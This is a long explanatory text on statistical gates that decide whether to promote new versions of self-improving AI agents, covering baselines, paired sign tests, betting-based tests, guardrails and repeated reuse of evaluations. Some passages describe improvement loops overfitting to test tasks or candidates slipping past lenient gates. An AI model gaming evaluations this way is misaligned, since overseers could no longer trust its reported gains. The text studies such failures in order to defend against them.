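In self-training, a model produces answers to problems and then trains on a selection of them. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked some of the evidence for such methods by putting an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, through the same evaluation as the trained versions. They looked at competition mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Following earlier work, they counted a problem as newly within reach if a later evaluation produced at least one correct answer in 128 attempts.

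The untrained copy gained 7 of 25 problems by luck, since a problem that the model solves once in a few hundred attempts can easily show no successes in one evaluation and one in the next. Across many pairs of evaluations of the untrained model, the share of problems gained ranged from 0% to 36%. One self-training method gained 32%, and another gained between 17% and 36% in three runs, so this measure couldn't distinguish either method from no training. Training on answers from a stronger model (*distillation*) gained 55% to 67%.

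Xu and colleagues then built a better baseline by pooling 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 attempts per problem. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times, distillation significantly improved results on 8 to 11, and three forms of self-training did so on 0 to 2. The evidence was inconclusive for the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved. The study covers one small model and three short rounds of training, so it doesn't rule out larger gains from self-training with other models or longer training.

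A team can run the same check on its gate by entering the incumbent as a candidate against itself. If the gate promotes the unchanged system more often than its stated error rate allows, the team should fix the gate before using it on anything else.

The study also found a case where identical limits were unfair to the better system. With a fixed cap on answer length, distillation looked like the most destructive method, though it was the most effective. The training had changed the style of the answers, and the cap apparently cut some of them off. Xu and colleagues caught this by recording how many of each version's answers hit the cap. A team that imposes equal limits should probably do the same.

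### Comparing proposers

Some loops change the proposer as well as the product. Comparing the new proposer's latest gain with its predecessor's does not show that the new one is better at finding improvements, because the two started from different systems. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, two systems both currently score zero, but any proposer would gain 0.1 from the first and 0.8 from the second. If the old proposer worked on the first system and the new one on the second, the new one would look eight times as good.

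The appropriate baseline for a new improvement procedure is the old one, starting from an identical copy of the system and with the same budget. Of 26 surveyed studies that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier procedure with a later one in this way.

### Counting the cost

An equal budget isn't always possible. A new model may cost more per call, or the candidate's main feature may be that it works for longer. The team then has to decide how much the gain is worth. If the incumbent costs $1 per task and the candidate costs $1.50, running the candidate on the 200 tasks costs an extra $100. If it solves ten more tasks, each additional solved task costs $10, compared with an average of $1.67 for those the incumbent solves. The team may find that worth paying if a failure takes an engineer an hour to fix, but not if the user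 can just run the agent again.

A registered cost limit prevents a team from settling this question after seeing a score it likes. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit its own prompts, tools and stored lessons. An edit passes the gate only if scores on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, fall by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new version costs at most 1.5 times as much as the incumbent. The gate rejected a playbook that the agent had written for itself because it exceeded the cost limit. This was the only gated attempt of its kind, so it gives little idea of how the limit would work over a long series of edits.

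A limit relative to the incumbent also allows costs to build up over successive upgrades. Five upgrades that each cost 1.5 times as much as the one before would all pass, and the fifth would cost 7.6 times as much as the original. A second limit, relative to a fixed older version, would cap the total increase.

### Decline by small steps

Quality can slip in the same way. Suppose a gate accepts any candidate that is less than one percentage point worse than the incumbent. Ten upgrades in a row could each be 0.9 points worse than the last and still pass. An agent that began by solving 60% of its users' tasks would end up solving 51%.

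Whether a real gate would let this happen depends on how strictly it applies the margin. A proper non-inferiority rule passes a candidate only if the test results rule out a loss of more than one point. On 200 tasks, a candidate that is truly 0.9 points worse would rarely pass. If the two versions differed on 13% of tasks, as in the example, that candidate would need roughly 800,000 tasks to pass most of the time. But a gate may instead accept any candidate that scores at most one point lower, which is two tasks out of 200. The same candidate would then pass about 55% of the time. Ganesan's tolerance of 0.03 is a rule of this looser kind.

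A fixed older version gives much better protection. If every candidate also had to stay within one point of the original 60%, the second upgrade, at 58.2%, would fail.

Medical statisticians call the problem *bio-creep*. A new drug may win approval by being not much worse than an existing one, and the next by being not much worse than that. After several rounds, the newest drug may be considerably worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how this could happen with diagnostic software, where the risk is greater because manufacturers can update their products quickly and cheaply. The researchers wanted a rule that could approve updates automatically under the kind of change control plan that the FDA had begun discussing.

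### Approval as a series of tests

Feng and colleagues treat approval as *online hypothesis testing*, a series of statistical tests that continues as long as new candidates arrive. Each test starts from the assumption that the candidate is unacceptable, and the gate approves it only if the data show otherwise. A candidate is acceptable if it is better than the older version on at least one measure and not worse by more than a margin on any. Errors accumulate over the series. If each bad candidate has a 5% chance of being approved, ten independent tests of bad candidates have about a 40% chance of producing at least one wrong approval.

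They propose two ways to limit such errors. The first is to cap the *bad approval count*, the expected number of bad approvals within a recent period. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with *any* version approved earlier, so a slow decline counts as an error even when each step looks harmless. In their simulations, the cap was 0.2 bad approvals over 15 time points. If a company proposed one update a month, this would allow an average of about one bad approval every six years.

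The gate that enforces this limit has an error budget. Each test uses part of this budget, and the gate recovers that part once the test is old enough. The gate compares the candidate with each approved version, from oldest to newest, and rejects it at the first comparison that doesn't show it is acceptable. It uses only data collected after the manufacturer proposed the candidate, so nobody could have tuned the candidate to that data.

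This rule may be too strict for a manufacturer that can tolerate an occasional drop in performance as long as its software improves overall. For that case, Feng and colleagues define the *bad approval and benchmark ratios*. A benchmark is an approved version that has also been shown to be better than the previous benchmark on every measure. The first ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the second divides the number of false benchmarks by the same total. Each new benchmark therefore increases the number of errors the manufacturer is allowed. The ratios use benchmarks instead of the simpler count of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that count by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions.

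They simulated six policies 50 times each, with a margin of five percentage points. The table shows *sensitivity*, the percentage of patients with a condition whom the software correctly identifies. The first two results columns give sensitivity at the end of the simulation, and the last gives the average over the whole run, rounded to the nearest point.

| Policy | Slow decline (end) | Alternating gains and losses (end) | Large improvements (average) |
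|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68 |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 79 |
| Compare with the latest version only | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77 |
| Compare with the first version only | 77.9 | 74.9 | 78 |
| Limit the bad approval count | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75 |
| Limit the two ratios | 77.7 | 79.9 | 76 |

In the slow-decline simulation, each new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. After two such updates, both measures were 1.25 points lower. A gate that compared each update only with the latest version approved about nine of them on average and lost more than seven points of sensitivity. The two policies with error limits approved about one and lost one point.

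Comparing candidates with the first version prevented most of that decline but did badly when the candidates first improved and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once the software was well ahead of the first version, this gate would approve almost any candidate that still beat the first version, even one much worse than the current version. It approved about 42 updates, while the policies with error limits approved about two and finished five points higher. The safest baseline in these simulations was therefore the whole set of approved versions.

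### When the data change

These guarantees assume that patients and their data stay much the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated a case where the ranking of the versions kept changing, so a candidate that was worse on average could look better for a while. The policy that limits bad approvals then averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Past results are a poor guide when the ranking changes this often. It also becomes unclear what counts as a bad approval, because an update that looks like a mistake this month may be the best version next month.

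A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), uses a family of approval strategies instead of choosing one in advance. The strategies range from cautious ones to ones that approve new versions quickly, and the method gives more weight to those that have worked well on recent data. It can also divide weight among several versions, so an update doesn't have to replace its predecessor all at once.

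The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. The gate excludes any version whose estimated risk is too far above that penalty, so there is always a safe fallback. Feng proves that, if conditions change only gradually, the average risk stays below the penalty plus a chosen margin. With a penalty of 0.20 and a margin of 0.05, for example, the average risk could not exceed 0.25, however poor the manufacturer's proposals were. In her simulations and tests on real data, the method learned to decline more often when performance drops were common and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable.

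This guarantee limits how badly the deployed system does on average, but it doesn't ensure that each new version is better than the last, which is what a promotion gate is usually meant to do. It also requires correct answers for a sample of cases at every step. A coding agent could pass some tasks to a person, but its team would still need a reliable way to find out whether the tasks it kept had succeeded.

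### Promoting too often

Feng's simulations used invented software, but *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a similar problem in a working loop. The loop looks for the most common reason an agent fails, has a model write a repair, and tests the repair on 50 questions and then on 100 held-out ones, all from LongMemEval-S, a test of memory over long chat histories. The gate promotes a repair if the held-out score rises or stays the same.

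In four of five runs, the final agent scored 5 to 10 points higher than the original. In the fifth, the loop promoted six repairs, but the score rose only from 78% to 79%. Five of the six were edits to the agent's prompt, with measured gains of 1, 7, 9, 0 and 1 points. The gate promoted the fourth edit even though it broke as many answers as it fixed, five of each.

Nakajima writes that the gate measured each repair against the agent with all its earlier repairs in place. But he reports that the comparison agent stayed near 79% throughout, even after the third repair had seemed to add nine points. The last two repairs therefore seem to have faced a weaker baseline than the third repair's score had suggested. Some of that nine-point gain was probably luck, since he estimates that scores vary by two to four points between runs without any real change.

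Making many promotions was not a problem in itself. Another run promoted four repairs and ended ten points higher, with at most one newly broken answer at each step. In the weak run, the original agent had already answered 88% of the 50 development questions correctly, which left less to fix, but the loop kept finding repairs that passed. Repairs can keep passing by chance alone. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that, if errors are independent, a loop that keeps every higher score would accept about three of 25 proposals even if none was any better.

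Nakajima suggests requiring a gain larger than the noise and stopping when the gains level off, though he hasn't tested either change. A team could also keep the best earlier version as an extra baseline and run it against the newest one on fresh questions. Fresh questions matter because the highest-scoring version was probably also one of the luckiest. Feng and colleagues use a similar rule, and it would give the team a version to return to if later promotions turned out to be worthless.

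### Do strong baselines slow useful change?

Every extra comparison takes time and money, and a good candidate can fail any of them by chance. A company whose changes are mostly improvements might do better to ship them quickly and fix the occasional mistake. Feng and colleagues' results partly support this. When every proposal was a large improvement, approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 79.0%, compared with about 75.5% for the policies with error limits.

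But most of that delay may come from requiring evidence at all, rather than from the stronger baselines. In another of the paper's simulations, a developer kept retraining the same model on a growing set of patients, and the early updates brought large gains. Approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%. Comparing only with the latest version reduced this to 84.0%, and limiting the bad approval count reduced it slightly more, to 82.5%. Never updating gave 57.4%. So if a team already tests its upgrades, checking them against older versions as well may add relatively little delay. Approving everything works well only if the proposals are good, which the team doesn't know before testing them.

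The three baselines don't all need to run every time. A team could reasonably compare every candidate with the incumbent, rerun a fixed older version every ten promotions or so, and test a simple alternative whenever a change adds a lot of cost or complexity. If the simple alternative wins, the team can promote it instead, often sooner than it could have finished the complicated version.

More seriously, a strict gate may throw away ideas that need further work. A new way of organising an agent's memory may be slightly worse at first and much better after a month of tuning. The team can avoid this by separating the search for improvements from the decision to promote. The part of Ganesan's system that searches for solutions to research problems keeps an archive of scored attempts, and new attempts can build on any of them, not only the best. A team could similarly keep developing a rejected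 harness without giving it to users.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts might carry out a thorough review every couple of years and leave decisions in between to the automatic gate. For an AI agent that changes every week, two years would probably be far too long, but the same arrangement could work with a review every few months. Reviewers could then also decide whether the fixed older version is still a useful comparison.

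## Telling a real improvement from noise in one comparison

Even with a fair baseline and a registered rule, the worse agent can get the better score by luck. The simplest case compares one candidate with one incumbent on fresh tasks, meaning tasks that played no part in building either version. Luck can produce the wrong result the first time a team uses these tasks, and reusing them for many candidates adds a separate problem.

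### Where the noise comes from

The choice of tasks is one source. Another 200 might happen to include a few more that suit the candidate, or a few fewer.

An agent's results also vary from run to run on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two settings of *temperature* (how randomly a model picks its next word), and ran each combination ten times. The gap between an unchanged agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

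A model run at temperature 0 should repeat itself exactly, but rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause differences. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (pieces of words), then wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. It went on to look in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place in the first run, but searched the whole directory and solved the task in the second.

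Setting the temperature to 0 can also change how well an agent performs. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0. A team that tests at 0 to reduce noise may be measuring the agent at a setting its users don't use.

When a model does the scoring, it is another source of noise. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a pipeline that replaced its judge, Mistral-Small 3.1, with version 3.2 and kept everything else the same. The set of proposals in the top 30% changed by 59%, and the new judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. A registered record should therefore fix the version of the judge as well as the test code.

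An unchanging judge still adds noise if it makes random mistakes. Suppose it gets 5% of verdicts wrong in the 200-task example. The two versions would then appear to differ on about 40 tasks instead of 26, and the candidate's lead would shrink from ten to about nine. An equally good candidate would do that well about one time in ten. (Systematic mistakes are worse, since testing on more tasks doesn't reduce them.)

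### Comparing the versions task by task

If the incumbent and the candidate run on different sets of 200 tasks, one set might be easier. Even if the two were equally good, the candidate would then beat the incumbent by ten tasks or more about 15% of the time. A *paired comparison* avoids this by running both versions on the same tasks and comparing their results task by task.

The 174 tasks on which the versions agree give no indication of which is better, so the comparison rests on the other 26. For results that are either pass or fail, the variance of the difference on one task is the share of differing tasks minus the square of the gain:

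0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275

Dividing the variance by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Without pairing, the standard error would be 4.8 points, and the team would need about 730 tasks for each version to get the same precision.

The benefit depends on how often the two versions agree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a model's accuracy. At 60% accuracy that is 0.24, almost twice the figure in the example.

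Two typical agents would therefore differ on about 48 of the 200 tasks. The same ten-task lead would then be 29 wins against 19 losses, and an equally good candidate would do at least that well about 10% of the time. The 26 differing tasks in the example suggest that the two versions are closely related and behave fairly consistently from run to run. A team can see how consistent its own agent is by running the incumbent against itself, which also tests the gate.

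### What a p-value of 0.038 means

The team's registered rule is a *sign test*, which treats each differing task as a fair coin toss. The 3.8% chance of 18 or more wins out of 26 is the test's one-sided *p-value*, usually written as 0.038.

This doesn't mean there is a 96% chance that the candidate is better, because that chance also depends on how often proposals are good. Suppose ten in every hundred proposals bring a real five-point gain, the rest change nothing, and the team tests each one on 200 fresh tasks. Five or six of the good proposals would pass, along with about three of the useless ones, so more than a third of the promotions would be false. If half of all proposals were good, fewer than one promotion in ten would be false.

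The p-value also doesn't give the size of the gain. The data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from almost zero to about ten points. The p-value applies only to the kind of tasks in the sample, as scored by that evaluator. If the 200 tasks are mostly small bug fixes, a low p-value provides little evidence about large refactorings.

### How many tasks a small gain needs

The table shows how many tasks a team needs for a real gain to pass the sign test about 80% of the time, if each version runs once on each task.

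| True gain | Tasks if the versions differ on 13% | Tasks if they differ on 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 320 | 590 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,700 |
| 1 point | 8,000 | 15,000 |

With only 200 tasks, a true five-point gain would pass only a little more than half the time, and a true two-point gain would pass about one time in seven. Passing on 200 tasks takes a lead of about ten tasks, or five points, so when a two-point gain did pass, the team would report a gain of about five points or more.

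Repeating each task is another way to reduce noise. Wang finds that, in paired comparisons, variation between runs is typically larger than variation between tasks. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison can detect a difference between a typical pair of models only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

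If a team can get new tasks, though, adding them is a better use of the same number of runs than repeating existing ones. Suppose two-thirds of the variance in the example comes from differences between runs of the same task. With five runs per task, the team could detect a two-point gain with about 940 tasks instead of 2,000, but it would need 4,700 runs of each version instead of 2,000. Repeats make more sense when tasks are scarce or expensive to write.

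Repeated runs also can't make up for an unrepresentative sample of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a typical agent in their study needs nine runs through the 500 tasks to detect a two-point gain, and 36 to detect a one-point gain. These figures account only for variation between runs. Nine runs could establish that a candidate is better on those 500 tasks, but not that it is better on the tasks users bring.

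Published rankings often rely on less evidence than this. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined the 45 pairs formed by the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified. To name a winner, Huang required a lead of at least two points and a 95% interval that excluded zero. The data could not support a winner in 39 pairs. Five pairs had a stable winner, and the result of the last pair depended on how much weight each type of task received. When Huang corrected for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner.

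That is partly because Huang gave each of the 12 code repositories equal weight, so a few tasks from a small repository could change the score a lot. The top ten also have similar scores because they were selected for ranking highest. But a candidate and its incumbent often have similar scores too. On tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, there wasn't enough data to tell which system was better in any of the six pairings among four systems either.

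### Testing by betting

The sign test assumes that the team fixes the number of tasks in advance and checks the result once. Checking after every task and stopping when the result looks good would produce more false promotions. PACE, which ZayxShawn designed for agents that repeatedly edit their own prompts, uses a test that lets the team stop at any time.

The gate works like a betting game. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half its current wealth on the candidate at each task where the candidate and the baseline get different results. A win multiplies the gate's wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If wealth reaches 20, the gate promotes the candidate. If the tasks run out first, the gate rejects the candidate.

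If the two versions are equally good, the game is fair, and the average wealth stays at 1 whatever the stopping rule. If more than 5% of such games reached 20, those games alone would bring the average above 1. So an equal candidate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever being promoted, however often the team checks the results. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so a long series of candidates can still produce many false promotions.

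The candidate in the example would end with

1.5¹⁸ × 0.5⁸ ≈ 5.8

which is well short of 20. It would fail unless its wealth had reached 20 earlier. The order of the results therefore matters. Eight wins at the start would bring wealth to 25.6 and end the test. Of all the possible orders of 18 wins and 8 losses, about 28% reach 20 at some point. A team that uses this test should put the tasks in a random order and record the order before the run.

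Allowing the team to stop early makes the test stricter. To finish with wealth above 20 after 26 differing tasks, a candidate needs 20 wins, while the sign test needs 18. Staking half also works poorly for small gains, because wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of differing tasks. If the versions differ on 13% of tasks, a candidate with a two-point gain wins about 58% of those. Its wealth then tends to shrink even though it is better, and its chance of ever being promoted stays below 30% no matter how many tasks the team adds. A smaller stake would fix this but would take longer to confirm large gains.

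ZayxShawn compared PACE with the simple rule of keeping any edit that raised the score, in two experiments. In the first, the agent's prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was sure to help. The simple rule kept about three edits per run, including the false promotions described earlier, while PACE kept only the helpful edit. With the larger of two models, PACE raised accuracy by 74 points on average, compared with 54 for the simple rule, which sometimes kept edits that did serious damage. With the smaller model, both rules raised accuracy by the same amount. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations.

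The second experiment had no large improvement to find, and the agent's answers varied from run to run. The simple rule still kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE kept fewer than one edit per run.

A paired test with a fixed number of tasks did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from requiring paired evidence at all. The evidence comes from a single family of small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters), with three to five runs per result, all by one independent author. The helpful edit also had a far larger effect than most upgrades do. In a milder version of the first experiment, the edit added about 18 points, and PACE captured 14 of them.

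### Weighing the tasks that break

The sign test gives a newly failed task and a newly solved one equal weight, but users may not. They have built habits around what the agent can do, so a task that stops working usually annoys them more than one that never worked.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, propose a gate for agents that edit a document of their own skills. It runs both versions on the same tasks and counts wins and losses. The gate accepts an edit only if it meets all these conditions:

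- The wins exceed the losses multiplied by a weight λ, which is at least 1.
- The wins are too many to be luck. The test assumes that an unhelpful edit wins a share λ/(1 + λ) of the differing tasks, which is one half when λ is 1 and two-thirds when it is 2.
- The edit breaks no more than a set fraction of the tasks the incumbent solves.

With λ at 1, the candidate in the example passes the first two conditions, just as it passes the sign test. With λ at 2, it still meets the first, since its 18 wins are more than twice its 8 losses. But it fails the second, because an edit with a true win rate of exactly two-thirds on differing tasks would do at least this well nearly half the time. To pass, it would need more than 30 wins against the same 8 losses. It also breaks 8 of the 120 tasks the incumbent solves, or 6.7%, so it would fail a 5% cap on breakages however many tasks it won.

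The tests compared SAGE with a gate that accepted any edit that raised the average, using four recent open-weight models and five benchmarks. Both gates had the same proposer and the same number of proposals. SAGE broke a smaller share of solved tasks in 19 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs and tied in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a set of office-document questions, the share was 42.8% under the averaging gate and zero under SAGE.

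Part of that drop is guaranteed because the gate rejects edits that break many tasks, so the final scores are better evidence. SAGE had the highest score in all 20 settings, by an average of 8.73 points. At any step it accepts only edits that the simpler gate would also accept, so its gain comes from the edits it rejected. A version without the statistical test gained 6.20 points, which suggests that protecting solved tasks mattered more than filtering out luck.

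SAGE requires pass-or-fail scores, and a team has to tune its weight, cap and significance level on separate data. Wang and colleagues also reuse the validation tasks throughout the loop, so the statistical guarantee covers only a single comparison, not the whole series.

### When a gate looks only for harm

Some gates promote a candidate without proof of improvement, as long as it doesn't seem worse than the incumbent. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. The gate estimates the probability that the candidate is more than three points worse than the incumbent. In its stricter setting, the candidate goes to a person for review if that probability reaches 40% and is blocked if it reaches 80%.

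They simulated 1,000 comparisons for each of several test sizes, with candidates that were truly five points worse, unchanged or five points better. They compared AGO with a simple rule that promotes any candidate scoring no more than three points below the incumbent.

| Tasks | Worse candidates promoted by the simple rule | Worse candidates promoted by AGO | Unchanged candidates AGO holds back | Better candidates promoted by AGO |
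|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 48.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 39.3% | 85.1% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 23.8% | 99.4% |

AGO makes fewer unsafe promotions than the simple rule at every size, but even with 200 tasks it promotes more than a fifth of the worse candidates. Its advantage comes from the stricter 40% review threshold, which also causes more false alarms. With a 50% threshold, it did about as badly as the simple rule. The simulation also treats the two versions' results as unrelated, so it doesn't show how much pairing would help. By contrast, the sign test in the 200-task example would almost never promote a candidate that was truly five points worse, but it would reject nearly half of those that were five points better.

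Failing to find significant harm does not show that there is none. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) give an example in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. A candidate is truly 20 points worse, the team tolerates a loss of 5 points, and the standard error is 10 points. A rule that blocks only significant harm releases this candidate 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

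Under the first rule, a noisier test is easier to pass, so a team could get a bad candidate through by testing it on fewer tasks. Under the non-inferiority rule, too little data leads to rejection.

The difference between the two rules grows when a gate checks many groups of tasks. In one simulation with 32 groups, a candidate exceeded the tolerated loss by 0.2 points in one group and improved in the others. The harm-seeking rule released it 99.7% of the time and the non-inferiority rule 2.6% of the time. The excess loss was small enough that releasing this candidate would not be a serious mistake. But the harm-seeking rule became more lenient as it checked more groups, because it required stronger evidence of harm in each one to avoid false alarms.

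Requiring non-inferiority can also block a better model when data is scarce. When Zhang and colleagues tried their gate on a small public set of handwritten digits, it kept the incumbent in every run, including runs where the new model was better on average, because there was too little data to rule out a loss in each group.

### Adding guardrail metrics

An upgraded coding agent can solve more tasks but be slower, more expensive or more careless with files. A gate can therefore require superiority on the main metric and non-inferiority on each guardrail. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains that Spotify uses such a rule to decide on changes to its app. In the paper's example, a change should increase the minutes of music people play without reducing podcast minutes by more than a set margin.

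The team has to set each guardrail's *non-inferiority margin* by judging what users would tolerate. For the coding agent, it might accept a 10% rise in cost per task but only a very small rise in the share of runs that damage files. Spotify also tests every metric for a significant decline, which can catch a real loss that falls within the margin.

Adding guardrails doesn't require a stricter significance level. A candidate that is unacceptable on one guardrail passes that guardrail's test at most 5% of the time, and further tests can only make promotion less likely. Main metrics do require a stricter level when success on any one of them is enough, because each gives the candidate another opportunity to pass by chance. A team with four such metrics should test each at about 1.25%.

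Guardrails do increase the number of good candidates that fail. Suppose a gate has one main metric and three guardrails, and a good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, it passes all four only 41% of the time. To bring the overall chance back to 80%, the team needs about a 95% chance on each test, which takes roughly 75% more tasks. Schultzberg and colleagues recommend planning for this when choosing the size of the experiment. The problem is smaller when metrics are related, because they tend to pass or fail together.

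Combining all the measures into a single weighted score would avoid the extra tests. But people would first have to agree on how much a point of accuracy is worth in dollars or seconds, and a large gain on one measure could hide an unacceptable loss on another.

Absolute requirements can be the harshest rules. Under the coding agent's record, a candidate is rejected if it loses any of the 15 tasks that involve deleting data. If the candidate's 8 losses fell at random among the 200 tasks, at least one would be among those 15 about 47% of the time. Some losses are only bad runs, so the rule would reject many good candidates. Dropping it would be a poor solution because a wrongly deleted database is worse than a delayed upgrade. The team could instead register several runs of those 15 tasks for both versions, and reject the candidate if its failure rate on any of them exceeds the incumbent's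 by a stated amount.

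## Reusing one evaluation for many candidates

The comparisons so far have involved one candidate and unused tasks. But good tasks take time to write, so a team usually runs every new candidate on the same ones, and the results influence what it tries next.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes three errors that can result from reusing one evaluation. A team that picks the best of several candidates may pick the luckiest. If it keeps testing for many rounds, a worthless candidate will probably pass eventually. And if it builds new candidates from earlier results, they may do well only on the tasks already used. Using new tasks in every round would prevent this overfitting, but some candidates would still win by luck.

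### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose a proposer submits eight candidates at once. None is better than the incumbent, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% among the eight candidates, so each needs a p-value of at most 0.00625. The candidate in the 200-task example had a p-value of 0.038, so it would pass as the only candidate but fail as one of eight. To pass as one of eight, it would need to win 20 of the 26 differing tasks instead of 18.

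The eight results usually aren't independent, because all the candidates are compared with the same run of the incumbent. If the incumbent scored low by chance in that run, all the candidates look better than they should. This dependence brings the chance of at least one false pass below 34%, but makes it more likely that several candidates falsely pass at once. The correction still works, though it is stricter than necessary.

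Picking the top scorer also exaggerates the gain, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. The standard error in the example is about 2.5 percentage points. If eight independent candidates were no better than the incumbent, the best of them would still look about 3.6 points better on average, or seven tasks out of 200. If all eight were truly two points better, the best would look about 5.6 points better. A team should expect the winner's lead to shrink on new tasks even when the improvement is real. It can get a fair estimate by running the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

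### Testing for many rounds

The same arithmetic applies when a team tests candidates one after another, and an automatic loop can run many tests. With eight candidates in each of 200 rounds, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 divided by 1,600, or about 0.00003. A candidate that differs from the incumbent on 26 tasks would have to win 24 of them to pass.

This correction also requires the team to know the number of tests in advance, which it doesn't if the loop has no planned end. The team can instead give each round a smaller share of the 5% than the last, with half going to the first round, a sixth to the second, a twelfth to the third, and so on. Round *t* gets 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)] of the 5%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however long the loop runs.

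### Building candidates from earlier results

Suppose a proposer tries 40 harmless rewordings of an agent's prompt. Each changes the result on one task and is as likely to break a task as to fix one. The proposer sees the scores, keeps the roughly 20 rewordings that fixed a task, and combines them into a new candidate. If their effects add up, this candidate wins roughly 20 tasks and loses none.

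Under the sign test, a candidate only as good as the incumbent would have about a one in a million chance of doing that. Correcting for all 41 tests lowers the significance threshold to 0.0012, and the combined candidate still passes easily. But it would do no better than the incumbent on new tasks, because each rewording would again be as likely to break a task as to fix one.

The proposer chose the candidate using only the scores, without seeing the tasks. This still violates the sign test's assumption that the candidate was chosen independently of these tasks. Real edits won't combine this neatly, but a loop that keeps whatever raised the score and builds on it can gradually overfit to the tasks in the same way.

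### Revealing less about the results

One solution is to give the proposer less information, as in the *reusable holdout* that Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. An analyst works with training data and uses the holdout only to check findings. If a result is roughly the same on both datasets, the analyst learns only that; otherwise, the analyst receives the holdout's figure with random noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, which lets people query a dataset without learning much about any single record.

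Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* in the same year for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and adjust their models to the public score. The leaderboard releases a new score, rounded, only when a submission clearly beats the entrant's previous best. An entrant who tried the 40 rewordings one by one would learn nothing from them, because a one-task difference is too small to change the public score.

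Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and return a single bit indicating whether the new model beat the best so far. A proposer could still overfit with enough of these answers, so they allow at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. That leaves about 14 million possible sequences of answers up to the seventh improvement. With the training data and the agent's random choices fixed, each sequence leads to one model, so only about 14 million models could have been the seventh improvement. A statistical bound can cover all of them at once.

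With 5,000 validation examples, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 points at the seventh. These limits hold simultaneously with 95% confidence. Hiding the scores lets a test set be reused for longer, but estimates from a small set are still imprecise. With 200 tasks, the same formula gives limits of about 12 and 23 points, which are too wide to judge a five-point gain.

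### Counting every possible history

Sun and colleagues' gate, REUSE, uses the same kind of counting to decide whether each new version is better than the last. It works like this:

1. Before the search begins, the team draws the evaluation tasks at random from the target population and keeps them from the proposer.
2. In each round, the proposer submits up to *K* candidates. It may use any development data and everything it knows about earlier decisions.
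3. The gate compares each candidate with the incumbent using a sign test. The limit depends on the round and on the number of earlier promotions.
4. If several candidates pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest measured gain.
5. The proposer learns which candidate won, or that none did. It receives no scores and no results for individual tasks.

If the team sets the total error rate α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that *every* promotion in the run is a real improvement. To achieve this, the gate gives each comparison in round *t*, after *p* promotions, an error budget of

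δ = α · *w* · *v* / [C(*t* − 1, *p*) · *K*ᵖ⁺¹]

Here *w* is the shrinking share for the round, 1/[*t*(*t* + 1)]. The factor *v*, equal to 1/[(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)], divides that share among the possible numbers of earlier promotions. The denominator is the number of comparisons that could have arisen by this point.

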